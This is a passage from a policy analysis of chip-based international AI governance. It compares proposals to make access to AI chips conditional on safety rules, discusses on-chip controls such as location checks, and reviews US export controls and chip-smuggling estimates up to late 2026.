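- Partial success is worth less. Every ton of carbon that a club saves does some good, whatever the countries outside it do. But if a single AI project could cause a catastrophe, one determined non-member might be enough. Nordhaus warns that damages with a catastrophic threshold raise different problems, and he leaves them out of the model.

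However, losing all access to frontier chips is a much heavier penalty than a tariff of a few per cent, at least for a state that wants frontier AI and cannot get it any other way.

Iverson (2024) has since extended the model to a case closer to a few countries setting rules for the rest. Countries in an outer tier must price carbon at a fixed fraction of the inner tier's average or face tariffs. The only stable inner tier consists of the United States and the European Union. Total emission cuts are four and a half times what countries would achieve without coordination, but only a third of the efficient level. The inner tier has a reason to raise its own carbon price, because doing so also raises the price required of the outer tier. A chip coalition could similarly require other countries to do only a share of what its own members do. This would be harder with safety rules, which can't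 be expressed as a single number like a carbon price.

### Five designs compared

Between August 2023 and October 2024, researchers and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, published five designs for using control of AI's inputs in this way. The designs differ in what they would require of other states and what those states would get in return.

| Design | Rule | Who checks | Penalty | Reward |
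|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | Minimum national standards for civilian AI | An international body certifies states; national regulators oversee companies | Import bans on goods that embody AI from uncertified states; optionally, no chips | Free trade in AI products and inputs |
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | National safety rules against catastrophic risks | A central body's experts, other members, and the intelligence services of powerful members | Expulsion, and with it the loss of frontier chips and software | A share of AI's benefits, possibly including cash |
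| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Regulation of frontier AI that meets international safeguards; tracking of chips | An International AI Agency | No large purchases of the best chips | Permission to buy them |
| NPT+ (Emery‑Xu and colleagues) | Only a few states develop the technology, under agreed norms of use | Mainly the tracking of goods between countries | Export controls and other pressure | Economic compensation, and use of AI through controlled services |
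| Entente (Amodei) | Support for a coalition of democracies; rivals give up competing | Not specified | No chips, and a militarily superior opponent | A share of AI's benefits |

Trager and colleagues' plan is the closest to Nordhaus's club because its main penalty is a restriction on trade. The penalty would therefore keep some force against a country that could make its own chips, as long as that country wanted to export. Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a state would have to adopt the import ban itself to gain a certificate. Countries normally prefer that others bear the cost of punishing an offender, but under this plan a member that kept trading with uncertified states would risk losing its own certificate.

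Certifying states instead of companies would also benefit the countries with leading laboratories, because their own regulators would deal with the laboratories and fewer foreigners would see the secrets. But the plan leaves out AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, so a government could move its most dangerous project into the defence ministry and keep its certificate. The import ban would also be hard to apply as AI spreads, since a customs officer can't tell from a machine part whether an AI system helped to design it.

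O'Keefe's Chips for Peace is meant to make joining attractive. Its rules would apply only to models with abilities that threaten global security, so complying would be less of a burden. It would also offer benefits that make access more valuable. These could include subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity and money. O'Keefe wants the countries that receive the benefits to help decide what they should be.

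The form of the benefits matters because members can leave. A country that leaves can keep any chips or model weights it has received, as O'Keefe warns, whereas the coalition can switch off a service or stop a payment. Nordhaus has a different worry about payments and excludes them from his club altogether. Suppose three regions have a surplus of 300 to divide, and any two of them can decide the split. An equal split gives each region 100, but two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of the pair a better deal. If members can always reopen the division, no agreement is stable. Fixing each country's benefits in the founding treaty might reduce this danger, but members would still be tempted to renegotiate.

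O'Keefe admits other problems. Nobody knows whether members can verify compliance at a cost they would accept. Chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, whose control inspired the scheme, so withholding them does more incidental damage. Governments may find it harder to regulate their own AI projects than those of private companies, and arms control bodies have often been short of money. Harvard JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a student commentary that supports the plan, asks what the United States would gain by sharing its most advanced technology and warns that excluded countries might form a rival coalition. It recommends inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they are not fully like-minded. Under the participation condition, this means making the offer before their alternatives to joining improve.

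Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is the purest example of conditional access. It copies Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which parties may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not accept international safeguards. Belfield would restrict only the most advanced AI chips, which he and his co-authors estimate make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips. He proposes to start with a registry of these chips, which would require reports from only six companies, then add audits and security features on the chips themselves. Members would withhold chips from states without approved AI regulation only in the fourth and last phase.

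Belfield argues that chip-producing states would agree to this because, once they have regulated their own developers, they won't want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI companies with lax rules much as a tax haven attracts money. The argument is convincing for states that already have strict rules, but much less so for those that have none. He also concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and that critics could call it unfair, as they do the nuclear treaty. He expects large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent it. But unlike an outright embargo, it would offer China a way to regain access to chips.

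Time is a more serious difficulty. Belfield expects that institutions for AI may take years or decades to build. He notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate, agreed on its model for inspections only about thirteen years after it was founded. His plan also assumes that more computing power will continue to produce more capable AI, and he writes that if that link weakens, so does the case for all of his institutions.

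NPT+ only partly belongs in this list, because a state that complies still gets no chips for frontier development. A few powers keep the technology and agree on norms for its use. Other states give it up, receive economic help, and can use advanced AI through services that those powers control. This works only if countries can benefit from AI without possessing its dangerous inputs. Emery‑Xu and colleagues write that such a regime would be "difficult or impossible to construct" if ordinary economies need the same chips as advanced AI.

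They also point out that partly restricting a state's access to chips can be worse than not restricting it at all. A state that has fewer chips than its rivals but still hopes to catch up may do less safety work, because testing takes chips and time it could use to catch up. This is a problem for any design that limits a hostile state's chips without stopping its project.

Amodei set out the entente in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually its adversaries would be isolated and better off accepting the same bargain. The entente is meant both to keep the coalition's lead and to change other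 states' behaviour, though the coalition would seek political support from them more than safety regulation. Accepting would leave a rival about as insecure as it could be, since it would have to live with an opponent that had deliberately acquired the means to defeat it.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. His main objection is that the plan assumes the democracies could control what they build. If developers are closer to building AI that surpasses people than to knowing how to control it, even the winner of the race will lose control of it. He would prefer that the United States and China each ban uncontrollable systems at home, out of self-interest, and compete on AI tools that people can control.

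In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that halting the technology is unworkable because authoritarian states would carry on. But in his view, democracies can gain a few years by denying those states chips, and can use that time to develop AI more carefully, with regulation to restrain the race among their own companies. This partly answers Tegmark's objection, since a secure lead allows more caution than a close race, but it does not show that the leaders would use the time that way. Amodei's own plan relies on speed to produce military superiority, so the coalition would be under constant pressure to use its lead to build more capable systems instead.

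### What controls built into chips could add

All five designs are weaker because a state keeps the chips it has already received. In the example above, the coalition had to catch half of all cheats when a caught cheat fell back to 40. If a caught cheat can keep using its old chips and falls back only to 60, the coalition has to catch three-quarters (30/40). Controls built into the chips could help by showing where a chip is, measuring what it does, or stopping it from working.

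In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the readiness of 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI hardware. Export controls, physical inspection and cloud companies' billing records were ready for use. Most controls built into chips were much further from ready.

| Control in the chip | What it would add | Readiness, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by software | Shows whether a chip has left its permitted country | Near-term; needs engineering but no basic research |
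| Meter for computation | Shows whether a training run exceeds an agreed size | Needs research and development |
| Expiring licence or off-switch | Takes away the benefit of chips already delivered | Needs research and development; politically speculative |
| Limit on links between chips | Makes it harder to combine chips into a large cluster | Speculative |
| Approval by several governments | Prevents any one government from acting alone | Speculative; no prototype |

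Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer, so several servers in different places can narrow down its position. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, and would cost less than $1 million in total over several years. The checks would not reveal what a chip is computing, but they would give a coalition a cheap way to make smuggling harder, and so weaken the excluded states' alternatives to cooperating.

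A meter would fill that gap by counting the operations that a chip performs. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's built-in software. Petrie proposes a more secure design in which thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip would each hold an allowance of computation that runs down with use. When it runs out, the chip would stop working properly until the licensing authority renewed the allowance. Ten thousand such circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Petrie doubts, however, that circuits so small would leave enough room for protection against skilled attackers.

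A hostile government could take a chip apart in its own laboratory, but opening and altering thousands of chips one at a time would be slow and expensive, so the controls don't have to be unbreakable. The paper suggests that they should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and ensure that tampering by a state leaves traces inspectors can find. A hidden flaw is more dangerous, according to the paper, because someone who inserts one during design or manufacturing could disable the controls on every chip of that type.

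The paper cites an estimate that full on-chip controls would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If the work had begun in April 2026, it would finish between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. The second stage might go faster because sales are growing quickly. At 2.5-fold growth a year, chips from the latest two years hold 84 per cent of all the computing power ever sold. But the coalition can insist on such controls only while buyers have no other supplier, and the paper warns that this period may end at about the time the controls are ready.

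Sovereignty may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. If a buyer's chips need regular permission from abroad, a foreign government could shut down its AI laboratories, and also its hospitals and banks if they run on the same chips. Nuclear inspectors, by comparison, cannot shut down a reactor remotely. In the invented example, an off-switch would lower the necessary detection rate from three-quarters back to one half. But the buyer would gain only 30 by joining (70 instead of 40), so it would refuse if it rated the danger of the switch above 30.

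Sharing control of the switch might reduce that danger. In one proposal, a chip would need approval from all or most of a group of governments before starting a large training run, and switching chips off could require the same approval. If the buyer's own government were in the group, a unanimity rule would let it block a hostile shutdown, but also one meant to punish it for breaking the rules. A majority rule would remove that veto but leave the buyer exposed if most of the other governments turned against it. Nobody has worked out which governments should belong to the group, who would hold the keys, or what a chip should do when one of the governments doesn't respond.

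## What happened when the United States used its control of chips?

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022, and in January 2025 it issued a rule that covered every country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces these controls. They are the best evidence so far of how a government uses control over chips, including whether it uses that control to spread safety rules.

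### The legal tools

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the bureau require a licence to export listed goods, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. How officials review applications matters more than the requirement itself. A presumption of approval makes a licence close to a formality, while a presumption of denial makes the requirement close to a ban. Case-by-case review falls between the two and leaves officials free to attach conditions.

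The bureau decides which chips need a licence using total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main threshold is 4,800, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 is also covered if it has enough performance for its area, which stops sellers from replacing one large chip with several small ones.

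A firm can get around a licence requirement for its country by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere. The bureau therefore also keeps the Entity List, which names firms that sellers need a licence to supply with specified goods, wherever those firms are. Because the list always lags behind newly founded companies, the bureau added a broader control in 2023 on AI chips for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

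The foreign direct product rule extends US law to factories abroad. It covers a foreign-made chip when two conditions hold. First, the chip must exceed the performance thresholds and either be a direct product of listed American technology or software, or come from a plant where a major piece of equipment is such a product. Second, the seller must know that the chip is going to a destination the rule covers. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI processor above the thresholds and orders it from TSMC for delivery to China. TSMC needs an American licence to fill the order because its factories in Taiwan use American machines.

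### From China to the whole world

The first controls, in October 2022, required a licence to send China advanced chips or the equipment to make them. The US government said China could use the chips to modernise its armed forces, design weapons of mass destruction and monitor its citizens. It named no steps China could take to regain access.

The 2022 threshold applied only to chips that also had very fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. The bureau closed this gap a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It also extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Gulf and Central Asian states, partly because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China.

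In October 2024, the bureau's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the existing programme for approved buyers to data centres abroad that accepted security conditions, though China still could not earn access this way. In December, the bureau restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made goods.

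### The AI Diffusion Framework

By then the bureau was worried about how many chips were exported as well as where they went. A country under no embargo could buy enough chips to train a frontier model, and thieves or smugglers could then take the chips or the model to China. The AI Diffusion Framework, published on 15 January 2025 in the last week of the Biden administration, therefore required a licence to send advanced chips to any buyer in any country, but relaxed the requirement depending on the buyer's country and security.

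The table gives quantities in H100-equivalents, following the conversion in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank.

| Group | Members | Ordinary buyers | Approved data-centre companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 countries, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit, if they certify that they follow the rules | No limit in allied countries; at most 25% of their AI computing power in the middle tier, and 7% in any one country there |
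| Middle tier | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 per country for 2025–27; small orders exempt, up to about 1,700 per buyer a year | Per company and country: a ceiling that rises from about 100,000 at the end of 2025 to 270,000 a year later and 320,000 in 2027 |
| Arms-embargoed | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others, plus Macau | Presumption of denial | Not available |

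American cloud companies with approved status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A middle-tier government could raise its country's quota to as many as 100,000 chips by assuring Washington that it would protect them.

The bureau set the company quotas so that an approved company's cluster would be about twelve months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. A middle-tier country could therefore meet every condition and still stay a generation behind. The national quota was even tighter, because it stayed fixed for three years while the most advanced models needed more and more compute. Its 50,000 H100-equivalents would have been about 0.1 per cent of the world's AI compute by mid-2026, based on the rough total of 44 million given earlier. The Carnegie Endowment nevertheless judged the quota large enough for most commercial uses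 in most countries, and considered India the most likely to reach it quickly.

The framework also created the first American export control on the weights, or trained parameters, of AI models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly ten times the level CSIS gives for GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Sending such weights outside the allied group generally faced a presumption of denial, though companies based in allied countries could hold them in middle-tier data centres under strict security. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to models trained abroad on chips under American jurisdiction. A company in Abu Dhabi that trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to another country.

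A developer would not have needed a license to publish its model's weights. The bureau exempted open-weight models because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal it. CSIS pointed out that the exemptions gave middle-tier developers a reason to publish their models and escape the control, which was meant to keep dangerous models contained.

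Companies that wanted approved status had to meet 19 security requirements, by CSIS's count. They had to protect their buildings, networks and staff, and show that they had no ties to foreign military or intelligence users. They also had to stop relying on advanced chips and network equipment from China and other embargoed countries, report their stock of chips twice a year, and open their records to inspection. Companies applying for quotas in a single middle-tier country had to list their customers and explain how they could prove that chips had not left the country. The bureau suggested doing this by timing signals to nearby secure servers, as in the location checks described earlier.

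One condition went beyond theft and smuggling and required applicants to have a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to start. This came closest to a rule about how people may use AI, but it applied to companies and did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

### How the middle tier reacted

India and Israel complained about being left out of the favoured group, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Poland and the Baltic states were also left out, although other NATO members were included. The framework described the favoured countries as having measures against diversion and firms likely to use AI in the common interest of the United States and its allies, but it did not mention that middle-tier countries could move up. Carnegie recommended that Washington say explicitly that they could, partly to counter the impression that it meant to exclude the Global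 South permanently.

CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most. Analysts had projected that the country's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, and Chinese companies such as ByteDance planned to lease much of it. The American company Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have put Oracle over the 7 per cent limit. But some middle-tier buyers would have gained. Companies in the Gulf and Central Asia, which had needed a licence for any advanced chip, would have had an exemption for small orders and a predictable quota for larger ones.

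CSIS thought that, in the longer run, middle-tier states might use open models to build a modest AI industry of their own and depend less on Washington, rather than seek promotion or join China's camp. In terms of the participation condition, the framework would have given them a reason to improve their outside option. This prediction is untested because the framework never operated.

### Withdrawal before anyone had to comply

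The framework formally took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to follow its main provisions until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration withdrew it. The Bureau of Industry and Security objected in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the framework would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." The Associated Press, in *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025), described the decision as a response to complaints from the technology industry and other countries. Governments that had objected to the framework's conditions therefore got the limits removed without meeting any of those conditions.

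The bureau promised a replacement and told its staff not to enforce the old rule in the meantime. It also warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. It based the second warning on existing catch-all controls, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The interim lasted eighteen months, during which billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

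### Sales to China, for a price

Policy on direct sales to China changed just as sharply. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits. By August the government was granting licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent.

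The bureau set out the formal conditions in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The H200's TPP is about the same as the H100's, so this opened the way for chips more than three times above the original threshold. An exporter had to certify, among other things, that:

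- sales to China would not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau would be no more than half of those to users in the United States;
- the buyer would screen its customers and keep unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips.

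The laboratory had to confirm that the chips were no faster than the exporter claimed, but nobody had to test the AI systems that Chinese companies would train on them. Under the volume condition, China could buy at most half as many chips of a given type as the United States, which would preserve the American lead in that product. The bureau explained that it wanted to prevent China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

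The new policy covered only chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company could therefore seek case-by-case review for a data centre in Shanghai but faced a presumption of denial for one in Malaysia, even though American officials might have found the Malaysian one easier to inspect.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in data centres abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this practice. The department wrote that the restrictions would make it harder for companies based in countries of concern to train advanced models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

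The rule took effect three days later. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the fullest account of how it works. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in embargoed countries. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several sites. The control also applies if a data centre first serves permitted customers and later switches to Chinese ones.

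Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The department exempted systems that online retailers and social media companies use, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The department also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories such as TSMC's. Under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), factories already had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise, and the new rule gives them fewer ways to do so.

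A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the department thinks buyers there are unusually likely to divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt. Brazil's inclusion is consistent with the Carnegie Endowment's warning in May 2025 that controls on one group of countries would push smugglers to another, perhaps in Latin America, and force Washington into further rounds of controls.

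The rule finally repealed most of the Diffusion Framework, the United States' most elaborate scheme for conditional access, including the quotas and the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips, which left the United States with the jurisdiction it would need to build another such scheme.

By then, Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 family of chips to China, even though the US government had approved the sales. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there under licence in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Its chair said national security concerns were changing the company's market. A Chinese buyer that had planned around the January policy therefore lost its supply because of Nvidia's decision, which no government promise would have covered.

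### What did each measure demand?

| Measure | What a buyer or seller had to do | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on China, October 2022 and 2023 | Nothing would have restored China's access | Hold back a rival |
| Data-centre approval, October 2024 | Protect the chips and report on them | Prevent diversion |
| AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | Stay within quotas; secure chips and weights; cut technology ties with China | Keep a lead and prevent diversion |
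| Sales to China, 2025 and January 2026 | Share revenue; put American customers first; screen remote users | Keep a lead and earn money |
| Data-centre rule, November 2026 | Get a licence before serving Chinese companies on a large scale | Hold back a rival |

None of these measures required another state to adopt an AI safety law. The Diffusion Framework, which was partly justified on safety grounds, came closest. The bureau wrote that a slower spread would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters and most advanced weights reached more countries. But a country couldn't shorten its wait by regulating its developers well. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House called for "critical security and trust standards" abroad, but the rule's conditions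 mostly concerned who could obtain the technology. The framework also didn't limit what American companies could train at home, so it would have done little to support the argument's fifth premise.

Washington never offered chips in exchange for changes to safety laws, so the record can't show whether governments would accept such an offer. It does show that one government can attach detailed conditions to chip sales almost everywhere, including conditions on a data centre's customers and network equipment. The same licences could include a safety condition, but checking it would be harder because officials would have to judge whether a foreign regulator enforces its law. The Carnegie Endowment already doubted that the Commerce and State Departments had enough staff to negotiate dozens of separate chip deals. Under President Biden, officials spent months helping to arrange a single agreement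 between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

### Would other countries believe a long-term offer?

A Malaysian data-centre company could import advanced chips freely in 2024. In January 2025 it learned that it would soon have to compete for a share of a national quota or apply for approved status. The United States dropped the quota that May and introduced a licence requirement in November 2026. Malaysia's government had little reason to expect any of these rules to last, and passing a safety law would not have affected any of the changes.

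In the invented example used earlier, a state should accept the coalition's rules only if it sees at least an even chance that the coalition will keep its word. Suppose it takes three years of reliable chip supplies to make compliance worthwhile. An offer with a 70 per cent chance of surviving each year has only a 34 per cent chance of surviving all three, so the state should refuse. For the state to accept, the yearly chance would have to be about 80 per cent. Two major reversals for the middle tier in less than two years suggest a lower figure, but the record is too short for a precise estimate, and most of it comes from one presidency.

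The law makes such reversals easy. The Export Control Reform Act lets the bureau change its rules without the usual public notice and comment, which is why the November rule could take effect in three days. This makes threats to cut off chips more convincing but promises to supply them less so. Disputes within the government add to the uncertainty. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule, which Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called unprecedented. Four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, on a trade blacklist, but Commerce had not done so. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. When asked about the dispute, Trump described both positions as acceptable.

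The United States has been steadier in its threats than in its promises. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend since 2022 towards tighter limits on China's access to computing power, despite interruptions. But the H20 and H200 sales weakened the threat too. China regained access to powerful chips without changing its AI laws, in exchange for payments by the seller and protection for American customers. An excluded state could reasonably conclude from this that it might do better to wait for Washington to change its policy than to accept rules it disliked.

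## Can excluded states get or make the chips anyway?

An excluded state can wait for Washington to change its mind, or it can strengthen its bargaining position by smuggling chips, renting them in another country or making its own. China is the hardest test of American controls because it has money, engineers and a large electronics industry, and has had four years to adapt. A poorer country would find all of these routes harder.

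H100-equivalents make the sources comparable, but the unit measures only peak speed. It overrates Chinese processors, whose less mature software leaves them idle more often, and underrates chips with fast memory. Nvidia's H20, for example, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, although it is arguably better at running a finished model.

### Licensed purchases

Legal purchases are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a spring 2026 estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts all of China's legal purchases since 2020 at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly half came from about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia sold from 2024 until April 2025. The H20s added somewhat under 200,000 H100-equivalents a year.

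Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 family to China and has left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). These chips earned $2.4 billion there in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) values the H100s in two smuggling cases at about $25,000 each. If the H200s sold for a similar price, $2.4 billion bought about 96,000 of them. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so the sales added roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. Licences reportedly allowed each customer up to 75,000 H200s (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*), so one large customer could have bought about three-quarters of that total.

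### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is much harder to measure. One widely cited estimate, 140,000 chips in 2024, comes from Grunewald and Fist at CNAS. They multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, but nobody knew how much a typical one sold, so they used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year for each. The resulting total ranged from 20,000 to 800,000 chips.

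In April 2026, Epoch AI combined this method with a second one. It listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for false allegations and shipments that never reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. This gave an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, compared with 700,000 from counting dealers. A weighted blend of the two estimates was 660,000.

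| H100-equivalents smuggled | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, based on CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The first two rows differ for 2024 because ChinaTalk counts all 140,000 chips as H100s, while Epoch AI, in converting the CNAS estimate, counts about a third of them as A100s, which are older and slower.

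The estimates depend heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of it, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. If 130,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases did reach China, the true total would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 1.3 million at 10 per cent and about 160,000 at 80 per cent. A single new case can also change an estimate considerably, as when one indictment raised ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

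Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on detecting individual cases. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the value per H100-equivalent in the largest known smuggling case, that would mean about 180,000 H100-equivalents passed through Malaysia. Trade figures can also differ for reasons other than smuggling, so the gap supports the larger smuggling estimates but doesn't prove them.

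### The prosecutions and Megaspeed

The largest case became public in March 2026, when the US Department of Justice announced charges against three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). According to Epoch AI's account of the indictment, $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a company that was passing them on to China, and at least $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025 alone.

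Other cases are much smaller. In *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, the US Department of Justice alleges that three people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips to ship through Thailand. In a Florida case, it alleges that defendants used false paperwork and fake contracts to send Nvidia chips on to China.

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Nvidia found servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. If the missing 50,000 processors went to China, they added about 111,000 H100-equivalents to the country's computing power. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

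On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese executive to the March case. They allege that he financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the servers were for. This is apparently the first official link between Megaspeed and smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). The Super Micro co-founder is awaiting trial. The other two defendants in the new indictment are fugitives, according to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026).

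The new charges could also lower the estimates. Epoch AI treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, and together they make up about nine-tenths of the computing power on its list. If some of the same servers appear in both cases, Epoch AI counted them twice. If the overlap were complete, the alleged total would fall from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000.

### What location checks could change

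Nvidia had to inspect Megaspeed's data centres to count the processors there. Location checks on the chips could repeat that count automatically, and Southeast Asia's geography would help. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres. That would rule out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away, and the Chinese mainland. In northern Vietnam, which borders China, a regulator would need a server much closer to the chip and a reply in about a millisecond, which ordinary network delays could easily prevent.

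The main benefit would be speed. If a whole shipment stopped responding to checks, the manufacturer could refuse the buyer's next order while investigators looked into it. Cases now take much longer to surface. The government put a hold on shipments to the company in the Super Micro case long before the indictment became public. But checks would have to be frequent, since smugglers allegedly moved $510 million worth of servers in about two months.

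Checks could also make smuggling less attractive. In the earlier invented example, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the coalition caught half of all cheats, or three-quarters if cheats could keep their old chips. Epoch AI assumes a detection rate of a quarter, well below both thresholds. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a Senate committee in December 2026 that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at the "customer's customer's customer". A location check would track the chip itself, whoever had bought it.

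However, China does not prohibit the sale of chips that the United States restricts, so its police have no reason to help recover them. Location checks also miss loose memory chips, which Chinese manufacturers can build into their own processors. Nor do location checks prevent chip rental, because rented chips are where the seller declared them to be.

### Rented chips

Export controls apply when an item crosses a border or changes hands abroad, but a company that rents computing power over the internet never takes possession of the chip. If a Shanghai company rents processors in Indonesia, the American export is a sale to Indonesia, and only data travels to and from Shanghai. Renting inside the United States involves no export of chips. The American government could have attached conditions to chips going to foreign data centres, but *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*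 (Tan, 2026) explains that it had historically chosen not to.

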